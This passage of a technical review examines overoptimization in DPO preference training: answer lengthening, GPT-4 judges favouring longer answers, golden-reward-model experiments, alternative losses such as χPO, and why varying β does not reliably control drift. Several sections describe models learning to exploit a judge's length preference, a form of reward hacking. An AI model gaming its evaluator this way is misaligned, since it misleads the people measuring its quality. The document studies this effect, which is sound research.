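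How much DPO lengthens answers also depends on the data. When Park and colleagues trained Microsoft's Phi-2, a 2.7B model, on UltraFeedback, DPO raised the average answer length on MT-Bench by only 9%, from 252 tokens to 276. The penalty reduced the average to 269 tokens and barely changed the score, which was 6.50 with the penalty and 6.48 without it.

### The gain of up to 20%

Park and colleagues report a gain of up to 20% in win rate when they control for length, but this figure doesn't compare the same run with and without the length penalty. At a given β, the penalty raised the win rate slightly on Anthropic-HH and lowered it slightly on TL;DR, and neither change was statistically significant.

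When models are compared at about the same average answer length, a model with a length penalty and a small β has a higher win rate than ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, by close to 20% on Anthropic-HH and close to 15% on TL;DR. Ordinary DPO at this β produces fairly short answers because the model barely moves from its reference, while the model with the length penalty moves much further. It's unclear whether the gains are percentage points or relative.

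The penalised models in this comparison also had significantly higher KL. The gain therefore shows that a model can use a larger KL budget to improve something other than length, but not how much the penalty would improve an existing run. The comparison is evidence against using length as a stand-in for drift, since models with the same average length had different KLs and win rates. Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between length and KL.

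Their paper reports its settings inconsistently. For TL;DR it gives α as 0.02 and 0.05 in some places and as 0.2 and 0.5 in another, probably because of a misplaced decimal point. It also names two different versions of GPT-4 as the judge. The general pattern is more reliable than any specific value of α.

### When the win rate stopped improving

Park and colleagues also followed two runs on Anthropic-HH at β = 0.1 for two epochs. In the ordinary DPO run, answers became almost twice as long as the reference model's within the first 10% of the first epoch, when the win rate peaked. Length and KL kept growing afterward, but the win rate did not improve. The 2023 DPO paper had already reported its best results on this dataset within a few hundred updates.

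With the length penalty, answers hardly grew and the win rate rose steadily through both epochs. The penalised model finished with a higher win rate than the ordinary one. Its KL was less than 40% of the ordinary model's, and its answers were little more than half as long.

Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly learns to write longer answers, which the judge favours, and then fails to learn more complex features of good answers. This would explain why their penalised run, which could not take this shortcut, improved for longer.

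The penalised run may also have kept improving because it was still on the rising side of its own hump, since it ended at less than 63% of the ordinary run's drift, d. If quality depended on drift and length had no effect, we would still expect a run that drifted more slowly to keep improving. To tell the explanations apart, someone would have to continue the penalised run until its KL matched the ordinary run's, or compare it with an unpenalised run at a larger β.

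### How a judge can hide a decline

As evidence of GPT-4's bias, Park and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 13-billion-parameter models, in which win rates had a 0.96 correlation with the average number of different tokens in a model's answers. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, because better models may also write fuller answers. But a correlation this high suggests that good short answers rarely win.

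The judge's instructions can add to the bias. For summaries, Park and colleagues asked GPT-4 which one better summarised the most important points of the post. A longer summary can cover more points, and the prompt didn't ask for brevity.

The table illustrates the effect with invented numbers. Quality as scored by a fair judge peaks and then falls, while the answers keep getting longer. The biased judge adds 0.01 to the model's log-odds of winning for every token by which its answer is longer than the comparison answer.

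| Stage of training | Extra tokens | Win rate, fair judge | Win rate, biased judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 45% | 45% |
| Quality peak | 15 | 50% | 54% |
| Later | 30 | 46% | 53% |
| End | 45 | 38% | 49% |

A fall of 12 points shrinks to less than 5, which could easily go undetected in an evaluation on 256 prompts. The apparent plateau in the Anthropic-HH run could therefore be a real decline.

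If answers in the 2024 Reddit sweep kept getting longer as KL grew, GPT-4 Turbo's preference for longer answers would have raised the win rates of the models that had drifted furthest. Their win rates fell anyway, so in that case the true decline was probably steeper than the measured one. That preference can't explain the decline, unless the longest summaries had become too long even for GPT-4.

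### The sweep with a length penalty

Rafailov and colleagues tested the role of length more directly by training the 2.8B Pythia model on TL;DR with and without Park and colleagues' penalty. In both versions, win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. The penalty changed the shape of the curve, and Rafailov and colleagues suggest that it might even make overoptimization worse.

They also report that the penalised model did worse than the ordinary one in "the lower KL constraint region", although it did better at matched length. The natural reading is that it did worse at small KL, which would make sense because longer answers are an easy way to raise win rates early in training and the penalty removes that gain. But elsewhere in the paper, a "lower KL constraint" describes runs whose KL grows steadily while their win rates fall. If it means the same here, the penalised model did worse at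 large KL, which would fit the suggestion that the penalty aggravates overoptimization. A fixed α has the strongest effect when β is small, so it could have made those models' answers too short.

The main result holds under either reading, and it is the best evidence that longer answers are not the whole cause of the decline. But the test used one model size and one dataset, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. The penalty also reduces lengthening without eliminating it, so longer answers could still explain part of the decline in the penalised runs.

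### How closely the implicit reward follows length

Park and colleagues also tested whether the model's implicit reward favored longer answers, by fitting a straight line to the reward as a function of answer length. Length explained little or none of the variation in reward (R²) on the preferred and rejected answers in the dataset, but between 30% and 46% on answers the trained models had written. They concluded that the problem arises on answers unlike the training data, as Gao and colleagues had argued was the case for separate reward models.

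Some of this correlation would appear even in a model with no preference for length. The log-ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens. When the model samples its own answers, each token's expected contribution, given the preceding text, is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. Longer answers therefore tend to have larger log-ratios.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose training changes a model's choice of words but not when it stops, and its answers average 50 tokens with a standard deviation of 20. If tokens contribute independently and the model's probabilities change only slightly at each one, length would explain about 17% of the variation at a KL of 2.5 nats and 44% at 10 nats. Park and colleagues' range of 30% to 46% is therefore weaker evidence of a preference for length than it seems, and the doubling of answer length is better evidence.

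Rafailov and colleagues ran a similar regression on models of all three sizes and at different stages of drift:

log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = γ|y| + error

The prompts came from held-out data, and each model wrote its own answers. R² was much higher for the 1B model than for the 2.8B and 6.9B models, and at every size it was higher when the KL budget was small. These results suggest that a model whose capacity is limited, by either its size or its KL budget, relies more on simple features such as length.

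Token-by-token accumulation can't explain how R² varies with KL, because it would make R² rise as KL grows, and the measured R² fell. The printed equation has no constant term, so its R² values may not be comparable with Park and colleagues'.

Length could contribute to the fall in quality at large KL even if the log-ratio depends on length most strongly at small KL. R² measures the share of the log-ratio's variance that length explains, not the size of length's effect. Suppose the variance is 6 at small KL and length explains half of it, or 3. If the variance at large KL is 60 and length explains a fifth of it, the amount due to length has risen to 12. Answers can keep getting longer while length explains a smaller share of the variance, as long as other changes grow faster.

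A more cautious conclusion is that the model makes its simplest changes early and that later drift increasingly consists of other changes. This is consistent with the penalised sweep, in which quality still declined. It also fits the difference between model sizes, since the 1B model relied most on length and began to decline earliest, although both could be because it is a weaker model overall.

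### Shorter answers from a different loss

Liu, Bai and colleagues took another approach in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (September 2024). For each pair, their loss counts the longer answer's tokens in full up to the length of the shorter answer, then multiplies the log-probabilities of the remaining tokens by a weight w between 0 and 1. With w = 1 the loss is ordinary DPO, and with w = 0 it ignores the extra tokens. If the two answers have 50 and 80 tokens, w applies only to the last 30 tokens of the longer one.

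Their theoretical case for this is weak. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two answers and find that the derivative is larger for the less likely answer, which is usually the longer one. But training changes the network's weights, and the resulting change in an answer's probability is proportional to that probability, so the two factors cancel. The derivatives with respect to the log-probabilities have the same size, β·σ(−βΔ), whatever the answers' lengths.

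The experiments are more convincing. Liu and colleagues trained three model families on UltraFeedback, starting from both a base version and an instruction-tuned version of each, all at β = 0.1. The table gives answer lengths and win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and corrects the win rate for its preference for longer answers.

| Model | Tokens, reference model | Tokens, DPO | Tokens, new loss | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, new loss |
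|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 220 | 266 | 208 | 6.7% | 10.4% |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 452 | 487 | 449 | 25.5% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 167 | 235 | 144 | 12.6% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 326 | 393 | 308 | 40.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2 7B, base | 173 | 204 | 155 | 10.2% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2 7B, instruct | 373 | 437 | 356 | 35.6% | 40.9% |

They report in the abstract that answers were 10–40% shorter than DPO's, though their figures for AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench give a range of 6–39%. In all six cases on AlpacaEval 2, the answers were also slightly shorter than the reference model's, yet the win rate was higher than DPO's. Preference training can therefore improve answers without making them longer, and lengthening seems to lower quality somewhat at this β.

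For Llama 3 8B instruct, quality rose as w fell from 1 to 0.5 and then declined as w approached 0, so some of the extra tokens carried useful information about what people prefer. The best w for Llama 2 13B chat was lower, at 0.3, and Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that weaker models are more sensitive to length. That agrees with the regressions on the Pythia models, but it rests on few models. Liu and colleagues also appear to have chosen w using the same benchmarks on which they report results, which probably inflates their results a little.

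The results compare losses only at β = 0.1, so they can't show whether the new loss would delay a decline at larger KL or only raise the whole curve.

Liu and colleagues compared Park and colleagues' penalty with ordinary DPO in six cases. The penalty had a higher length-corrected win rate in four of them, but it scored lower in five on MT-Bench, which does not correct for length. A method that shortens answers can therefore look better or worse than DPO depending on whether the evaluation corrects for length.

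### Two judges, opposite verdicts

An even sharper disagreement appears in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, from June 2025. The researchers trained a 3B Llama model on Anthropic-HH for one epoch at β = 0.05, with and without Park and colleagues' penalty, and compared its answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. They ran each configuration with three random seeds. The AlpacaEval and MT-Bench scores come from models trained on UltraFeedback.

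| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO with length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate, reward model as judge | 81.77% | 83.85% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | 71.1% | 58.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 5.81% | 3.71% |
| MT-Bench score | 5.39 | 5.24 |

The penalised model led by 2 points under the reward model but trailed by 13 under the GPT judge. The paper calls that judge "GPT-4", but its appendix names the cheaper GPT-4o mini. Even with only 256 prompts, a 13-point gap across three seeds is too large for sampling error to explain.

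The obvious explanation is that GPT-4o mini rewards length more than the reward model does, so removing length hurts results more under its judgement. But the penalty may also have damaged the answers in ways the reward model did not detect, since that model was trained on the same kind of preference data. Park and colleagues' penalty did no measurable harm on Anthropic-HH with GPT-4 as judge, so the 2025 runs may also have used a stronger penalty. The paper reports neither α nor answer length for these runs, so all three explanations remain open.

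The same researchers also tried the length penalty on Reddit summaries, with the reward model as judge. At β = 0.01, the penalised model's win rate still fell as training continued. The hump therefore remained under a length penalty when the judge was not GPT-4 and the model came from a different family.

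## The 2025 repetition on Llama with a reward model as judge

The Reddit runs with a length penalty are part of a larger experiment that Nguyen and colleagues describe in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. They repeated the central test of the 2024 sweep on a newer model and used the same reward model to label the training pairs and judge the results.

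### How the experiment worked

The design follows Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments. Nguyen and colleagues trained a "golden" reward model on human comparisons from TL;DR and Anthropic-HH, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. It agreed with the human choice on 75.2% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label the TL;DR training pairs, so perhaps one label in four differs from the one a person would have given.

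The language model was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, first fine-tuned on summaries. Preference training ran for two epochs at β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, with three random seeds. The learning rate peaked at 10⁻⁶, twice the rate in the 2024 sweep, and each batch held 64 pairs instead of 128. Three seeds are an improvement on the 2024 sweep, which ran each configuration only once, but they still give a poor estimate of the spread. A 95% interval from three values extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average, compared with about 2 for a large sample.

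They compared ordinary DPO with four variants: DPO plus a term that rewards high probability for the preferred answers (RPO), DPO with Park and colleagues' length penalty, χPO, and a new loss of their own. Their general equations also apply to IPO, but the reported results cover only DPO and its variants. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether IPO's curve at 6.9B was flat in 2024 because IPO prevents the decline in quality or because the decline had not yet appeared.

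For each of 512 test posts, the trained model wrote two summaries, and the golden model compared them with the preferred summaries in the training set. Sampling used a top-p of 0.95 and a temperature of 0.7, down from 1.0 in the 2024 sweep. The lower temperature may hide some of the odd text that a model writes after drifting far from its starting point.

### Where the curves rose and fell

At β = 0.01, DPO, RPO and length-penalised DPO drifted far from the reference model, and their win rates fell as KL grew. Among the existing methods, only χPO avoided this decline.

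χPO changes the implicit reward. If t is the ratio of the trained to the reference model's probability of an answer, DPO's implicit reward is β·log t and χPO's is β·(log t + t). When an answer becomes e⁵ times more probable, its implicit reward rises by 5β under DPO and by about 152β under χPO, so the model can satisfy the same preference with much less drift. The extra term does little when both answers lose probability, because t then stays between 0 and 1.

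For the methods that declined, win rates peaked after 30–40% of the data. Nguyen and colleagues show two epochs of training but don't specify whether this share refers to one epoch or both. The peak therefore came 30–40% or 60–80% of the way through the first epoch, respectively. Either way, quality began to fall before the model had seen every pair once, as in the 2024 sweep.

They plotted win rate against d and drew the 2022 formula through the points. They give no coefficients, fit errors, or peak positions for the existing losses. If each curve uses only the final models, three values of β give only three positions on the d axis, and a formula with two coefficients can pass close to most sets of three points. The plot is good evidence that quality declines, but it is a weak test of the formula.

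The new loss multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a capped weight, which compares how likely the trained model and the reference model are to write those two answers. These weights shrink as the trained model moves away from the reference model, so training slows down. In the plot at small β, the model trained with this loss stops near d = 5.5, about 30 nats, and its win rate doesn't fall.

The paper's printed formula for estimating the plotted KL drifts contains an error. The standard estimator adds π_ref/π − 1 to each answer's log-ratio, a correction that averages zero over the trained model's own answers, but the paper prints the fraction upside down. The printed version would add about 10¹³ to a log-ratio of 30, and an estimate of 30 nats from it would imply a true KL of at most 3.3. The error is probably a misprint that didn't affect the plot, but the drifts are still safer for comparing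 methods within the experiment than for comparing them with other studies.

The same plot includes curves for Anthropic-HH, but Nguyen and colleagues don't discuss them separately. The only numbers they give for this dataset come from one epoch at β = 0.05, and one point per loss can't show a peak.

### Why the loss stopped restraining the model

Nguyen and colleagues also propose a cause for the drift. Near the starting point, direct alignment losses act partly as a penalty on Δ². Write ℓ for an answer's log-ratio, log(π/π_ref). If the reference model wrote both answers in each pair, the average of Δ²/2 is the variance of ℓ, and its gradient is

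2·E[ℓ·∇log π] + 2·KL(π_ref ‖ π)·E[∇log π]

They argue that the KL term pushes down the probability of both answers, and more strongly as the model drifts. But the other term pushes the opposite way. If every answer the reference model writes has lost K nats, then ℓ is −K for all of them, the forward KL is K, and the two terms cancel. The penalty therefore neither causes nor counteracts a uniform fall. This matches the earlier point that lowering both answers equally leaves the margin unchanged.

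In a toy problem with four possible answers, they compared the gradient of this penalty with the gradient of a true KL penalty. The two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction at large β, but the agreement deteriorated quickly at small β, where they sometimes pointed in opposite directions. This is consistent with the worst declines appearing at β = 0.01, though a toy problem can't show how much of a language model's decline this mismatch explains.

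### One model as labeller and judge

In the 2024 sweep, people labelled the pairs and GPT-4 judged the summaries. If GPT-4's judgments differ from people's preferences, learning those preferences can lower a model's win rate. For example, if people prefer summaries of about 40 tokens and GPT-4 rates longer ones higher, a model that learns from its labels to shorten its long summaries will have a lower win rate.

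Using the golden model in both roles removes this explanation. If training recovered the golden model's reward exactly, a larger KL budget could not lower the average reward, and the win rate would normally follow the reward. A fall in win rate must therefore come mostly from errors in what the language model learned from its pairs, so the 2025 decline is clearer evidence of overoptimization than the 2024 one.

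The golden model is itself learned, so its errors affect the measured curves. It trained on the same kinds of answers as the language model, so the two may make the same errors on unfamiliar text. Gao and colleagues expected such shared errors to hide some overoptimization, especially when the proxy is close in size to the golden model. Here the golden model has less than three times as many parameters as the language model, and both come from the Llama family. The golden model could also give low scores to summaries that are unusual but good, which would exaggerate the decline.

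On Anthropic-HH, the choice of judge affects other runs as well as the length-penalised ones. The results are win rates against the dataset's preferred answers, averaged over three seeds.

| Loss | Reward model as judge | GPT-4o mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| RPO | 81.5% | 66.5% |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% |
| Importance-weighted DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% |

With the reward model as judge, DPO, RPO and χPO score within 0.5 points of each other, which is less than the spread between seeds for χPO. With GPT-4o mini as judge, DPO scores 4 to 5 points higher than RPO and χPO. Both judges rank the new loss first. Whether χPO looks better or worse than DPO would therefore depend on the judge, at least at this β.

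Mahadik and Golebiowski found much closer agreement between two language model judges, one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family. Each judge ranked nine DPO settings for Qwen3 models of five sizes. The rank correlation between the judges was between 0.90 and 0.98 for the four models with 1.7 billion parameters or more. For the 0.6B model it was −0.27, which isn't clearly different from zero, since a correlation across nine settings has to reach about 0.7 before chance is an unlikely explanation. They suggest that the smallest model's answers may be too similar to tell apart. Agreement between the judges makes it unlikely that one judge's quirks produced the rankings, but both could share a bias, such as one toward long answers.

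### Baselines at weak settings

Nguyen and colleagues were proposing a remedy, which gave them a reason to show existing methods at their worst settings. They used β = 0.01 for their main comparison, the smallest value they tried and the one where they say their loss helps most. On Anthropic-HH at β = 0.05, their loss led ordinary DPO by only about 3 points with either judge. They also used the same learning rate for every method, although the best rate may differ between losses.

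*LSC-DPO* (2026), which also proposes a new loss, shows how much this choice can matter. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 at five values of β. Methods that adjust β during training start from the listed value.

| β | DPO | New loss | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2% | 22.7% | 3.5 |
| 0.05 | 10.4% | 19.6% | 9.2 |
| 0.10 | 8.7% | 19.1% | 10.4 |
| 0.30 | 8.3% | 15.3% | 7.0 |
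| 0.80 | 6.6% | 15.2% | 8.6 |

The lead over DPO would have been three times as large at β = 0.10 as at DPO's best setting, β = 0.01. DPO also declined at β = 0.01 in the Llama runs on Reddit summaries. Its win rate here falls steadily as β grows, so these five runs cover only one side of any hump, and a β below 0.01 might have scored higher or lower.

The incentive is a reason to distrust the size of a reported decline, but not to dismiss the decline itself. Mahadik and Golebiowski were not promoting a rival loss, and they also found settings that made the model worse than its starting point. They varied the learning rate and β together on the 4B model. The best setting scored about 295 Elo points above the worst, which corresponds to winning 84.5% of comparisons, and 176 points above the reference model. The worst setting was therefore about 119 points below the reference model and would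 win only about a third of comparisons against it. Settings that barely moved the model would have scored about the same as the reference, so a score this low points to harmful drift, although they compared scores by setting and not by KL.

Their results also count against blaming small β alone. At 4B, the best setting for chat quality and the best for fixed tests such as maths and commonsense questions both used β = 0.01, with learning rates of 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ respectively. The loss on held-out pairs was again a poor guide to quality. Its rank correlation with chat scores was only 0.18 across all sizes, and at 0.6B the setting with the lowest loss had the worst chat score.

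### Later curves for ordinary DPO

The most detailed later figures come from Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They trained the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on TL;DR for four epochs at β = 0.01, adjusting only small add-on matrices. GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries of 512 posts with the reference model's, so the curve starts at 50%. SquaredPO is the loss they propose.

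| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

The reported uncertainties are between 0.7 and 1.3 points, so DPO's 17-point fall is far too large to be noise, but its 1.8-point gain in the first epoch is barely detectable. The results therefore clearly show the decline in a hump-shaped curve but give little evidence of the initial rise. χPO declined much less than DPO, as in Nguyen and colleagues' runs, but still ended slightly below its starting point. SquaredPO stayed flat, but it gained almost nothing over the reference model, so its stability on this task may partly reflect how little it changed the summaries.

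Pipano and colleagues also tracked the probability of the preferred summaries in the training data. Of the summaries whose probability fell during the first epoch of DPO, 99.63% became less probable in each of the next three epochs. Under SquaredPO the share was 4.21%. The win rate under DPO fell while the model was steadily moving probability away from the preferred summaries, though that doesn't prove one caused the other.

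People labelled these pairs and GPT-4 judged the results, so disagreement between the human labels and GPT-4's judgments may have contributed to the fall. The risk is probably greater here than in the 2024 sweep because the reference was a chat model that had not been fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. Training on these short, informal summaries may have moved it away from a style that GPT-4 rated highly.

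Barla and colleagues also plotted DPO's win rate against epochs instead of KL, so nobody can place their peaks on the d axis or use them to test the 2022 formula. They describe the drop after the first few epochs as significant but print no win rates for ordinary DPO. For χPO they give the win rate over the starting model at the best epoch, which was 70.7% for a Llama model and 82.8% for a Mistral model. Reporting the best epoch favors χPO compared with measuring at the end of training, and it doesn't show how far quality fell afterwards.

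The study used β = 0.1 and a single seed. GPT-4's scores determined the preferred answers, and a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters judged the results, so the labeller and judge were again different models. Barla and colleagues report that quality rises and then falls for every model they trained. The largest has 34 billion parameters, about five times as many as the largest in the 2024 sweep. This is some evidence that the decline isn't limited to small models, although it can't show whether the peak moves with size.

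Mahadik and Golebiowski, Pipano and colleagues, and Barla and colleagues left out IPO and SLiC, so their results repeat the 2024 finding only for DPO.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found no decline in a sweep of five β values, but it used online DPO, a different procedure in which the model writes new answers throughout training and a proxy reward model supplies the preferences. A separate gold judge scored the models. The peak gold score rose from 357 Elo points at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, though it did not rise at every step.

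Fresh answers may prevent some of the decline, because the proxy then rates text the model currently writes. But the runs may also have ended too early to show a hump. The KL values at those two peaks were 0.061 and 0.887. If they are totals in nats per answer, the larger one corresponds to d = 0.94, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' new loss stopped at d = 5.5. The researchers caution that the KL values come from smoothed logs and don't establish a safe level of drift. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which quality also eventually declined with online methods, though less than with methods trained on a fixed set of pairs.

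## Why changing β does not reliably set the KL budget

The sweeps described so far vary β to vary drift. In the objective behind DPO, β weights the penalty on drift from the reference, so a smaller β should let the model move further away. In August 2026, Kruzhilov reported DPO runs in which lowering β below a certain point left the model closer to the reference. At the smallest β, the model hardly moved.

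### A sweep in which KL rose and then fell

Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on about 36,000 human comparisons from the public dataset HelpSteer3. Training lasted six epochs, or about 9,000 updates, and adjusted only small matrices added to the model. Every run used the same learning-rate schedule and plain stochastic gradient descent, which moves the weights by the gradient times the learning rate.

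Kruzhilov estimated KL by sampling eight answers to each of 256 held-out prompts and averaging the log-ratio per token. The averages over five seeds were 0.04 nats per token at β = 0.0005, 0.35 at 0.001, 0.83 at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. The seeds differed by only about 0.01 at the last two settings, so the drop between them isn't noise. These drifts are also large, since 0.83 nats per token over a 100-token answer is 83 nats, or d = 9.1.

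In a finer sweep of 14 β values, KL peaked at about 1 nat per token, between β = 0.0025 and 0.003. It then fell steadily as β grew, to 0.01 at β = 0.3. Developers expect this decrease, but below the peak KL rose with β.

### How β changes the size of each step

The DPO loss on one pair is −log σ(βΔ). The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and the chain rule brings out a factor of β:

∂L/∂Δ = −β · σ(−βΔ)

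β therefore has two effects. Inside σ, a smaller β keeps the push on a pair from fading until its margin is large, which allows more drift. In front of σ, a smaller β weakens the push from the start. Under plain gradient descent, this factor works like a change in the learning rate, so halving β halves the first step.

At the start of training, Δ is 0 and the slope is β/2. Kruzhilov checked this by dividing the size of the first logged gradient by β. The ratio stayed constant to within about 2% between β = 0.0005 and β = 0.01.

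The table shows the size of the slope, in thousandths, at several margins.

| Margin Δ | β = 0.001 | β = 0.002 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 2.69 |
| 250 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 424 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

At β = 0.01 the push starts five times as strong as at β = 0.002. The two are equal at a margin of about 250, and beyond that the push is stronger at the smaller β. A run with β = 0.002 can therefore overtake one with β = 0.01 if training lasts long enough, as happened after the third epoch in Kruzhilov's experiment.

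To turn this into a formula, Kruzhilov assumes that training on a pair effectively stops once the slope falls below a tolerance τ. The tolerance stands for everything that halts progress in practice, including noise in the gradients, the falling learning rate and the limited number of updates. Setting β·σ(−βΔ) equal to τ gives

β/(1 + e^(βΔ)) = τ

Δ* = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

The slope is never steeper than β/2. If β is 2τ or less, the slope is at or below the tolerance τ when training begins, and the formula gives no movement. Kruzhilov calls this range of β the dead zone.

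Setting the derivative of Δ* with respect to β to zero gives log v = 1 + 1/v, where v = β/τ − 1. The only solution is v ≈ 3.59, so the margin is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ. With τ = 0.0006, the margin peaks at about 464 when β ≈ 0.0028. The formula gives no movement at β = 0.001, a margin of about 424 at β = 0.002 and about 275 at β = 0.01.

In the forms that the 2024 sweep used, the slopes of IPO and SLiC at zero margin are also proportional to β, at 2β for IPO and β for SLiC. Under the same stopping rule, IPO doesn't move when β is τ/2 or less, and its margin peaks at β = τ. SLiC doesn't move when β is below τ, and otherwise reaches its full margin of 1/β. These two results are untested, because Kruzhilov's sweeps cover only DPO. In the version of IPO that omits the factor β², the slope at zero margin is instead 1/β, so a smaller β makes the first step larger.

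### How well the stopping formula fits

Kruzhilov obtained τ by dividing the β at the observed peak by 4.6, so the formula matches that peak by construction, and the match is not evidence for the formula. A separate fit to the shape of the measured margins gave a similar τ of 0.00064, but that fit used the same sweep, and Kruzhilov describes the agreement as a consistency check.

A rival explanation needs no tolerance at all, because runs with a small β may simply run out of updates. In Kruzhilov's approximation for a single pair, each update raises the margin by η·g²·β·σ(−βΔ), where η is the learning rate and g measures how strongly the margin responds to changes in the weights. Adding up the updates gives

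Δ + (e^(βΔ) − 1)/β = β · g² · H

where H is the sum of the learning rates over the run, about 0.91 here. Kruzhilov estimated g at about 250 from the first gradients. The last column of the table solves this equation with g held at that value. The measured figures are averages over held-out pairs, taken at the epoch with the lowest held-out ranking loss.

| β | KL per token | Measured margin | Stopping formula | Limited updates only |
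|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0 | 14 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 424 | 55 |
| 0.003 | 0.99 | 152 | 462 | 80 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 275 | 162 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 105 | 112 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 | 21 | 28 |

The stopping formula fails at small β. At β = 0.001 it predicts no movement, but the model reached a KL of 0.35 nats per token, more than 40% of the value at β = 0.002. Kruzhilov accepts that the dead zone isn't absolute and suggests that random variation between batches can still move the model. Counting updates fits these runs better, predicting margins of 14 and 28 where the measured values were 16 and 28. But it puts the peak near β = 0.012, about four times too high. Part of the reason may be that g isn't constant, since in Kruzhilov's reconstruction it rises to about 360 by the end of the first epoch.

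Both calculations produce a rise followed by a fall, so the reversal doesn't depend on the exact stopping rule, only on the factor β in front of the slope and a limited amount of training. The size of the margin is less well explained. The stopping formula gives the limit for a single pair, and the measured averages are 27% to 59% of that limit wherever the formula predicts any movement.

The tolerance τ also depends on the learning rate η. For a given noise level, τ is proportional to 1/(η·g²), so doubling η should halve both τ and the β at which quality peaks. The 0.0025 threshold is therefore not safe to reuse for another model or learning rate.

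Dividing the loss by β removes the factor of β in front of the gradient and leaves the best possible model unchanged. The stopping margin becomes (1/β)·log((1 − τ)/τ), which always grows as β shrinks. Under plain gradient descent, dividing the loss by β is the same as raising the learning rate in proportion to 1/β. Kruzhilov compared the two versions on HelpSteer3 with matched learning rates and eight seeds and found no significant difference in any quality score. The reversal is therefore a side effect of changing β while holding the learning rate fixed, as a typical β sweep does.

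*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives independent support for the algebra by deriving the same gradient, with β in front. The measured reversal, however, comes only from Kruzhilov's runs, which used models of at most 4 billion parameters and adjusted only add-on matrices. Kruzhilov also found that very small values of β stalled training on two other datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic-HH, but those tests didn't map out a peak.

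### Humps against β and humps against KL

Even if answers kept improving as a model drifted further from the reference, with no overoptimization, quality plotted against β in Kruzhilov's sweep would form a hump. It would peak for β between 0.0025 and 0.003, where the drift was largest. Anyone who assumed that a smaller β always means more drift would blame the fall at small β on overoptimization, although those models had barely left the reference.

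Suppose quality peaks at a KL of 0.5 nats per token. Plotted against β, quality would then have two peaks, near 0.0013 and 0.011, with a dip between them where the KL is above 0.5. A coarse grid of β values could miss one or both peaks.

Plotting quality against measured KL avoids this confusion. A model that has hardly moved appears at the left of the plot, near the reference model's score, whatever its β. If quality falls at the right, the models there did drift, so too little training can't explain the fall. This doesn't prove that drift caused it, because two models with the same KL can differ in other ways. A hump against β is weaker evidence of overoptimization because too little training could also produce it.

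In *LSC-DPO*, DPO's length-corrected win rate fell steadily as β grew, reaching 6.6% at β = 0.8, against 6.8% for the reference model. This suggests that the model trained at β = 0.8 hardly moved from the reference, and that the fall at large β came from too little training. Without KL values for these runs, this remains an inference.

Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 sweep didn't measure answer quality, so it shows a hump only in drift. A smaller experiment on UltraFeedback measured quality for two DPO settings with the same product of β and learning rate, using four seeds each. It used AlpacaEval 2 win rates, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge, and IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions.

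| Measure | β = 0.01, learning rate 10⁻³ | β = 0.02, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO loss on held-out pairs | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| IFEval, strict | 78.2% | 79.8% |

The model that drifted about three times as far in KL scored 14 points lower on AlpacaEval 2, but the two losses were almost identical. The DPO loss depends only on the product βΔ, so it can't be used to tell which model has moved further. Two settings are too few to locate a peak, but the result supports measuring KL directly instead of inferring it from β or the loss.

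### What this means for the 2024 sweep

The problem affects the 2024 sweep on Reddit summaries much less than it affects Kruzhilov's runs. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against measured KL, so a run that stayed close to the reference model could not be mistaken for one that had moved far from it.

They also used RMSProp, which cancels most of the factor β. Kruzhilov worked this out for Adam, a related optimiser. Write β·m for the running average of the gradient on one weight and β·s for its recent typical size, so that m and s don't contain the factor β. Adam's update is then proportional to

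β·m/(β·s + ε)

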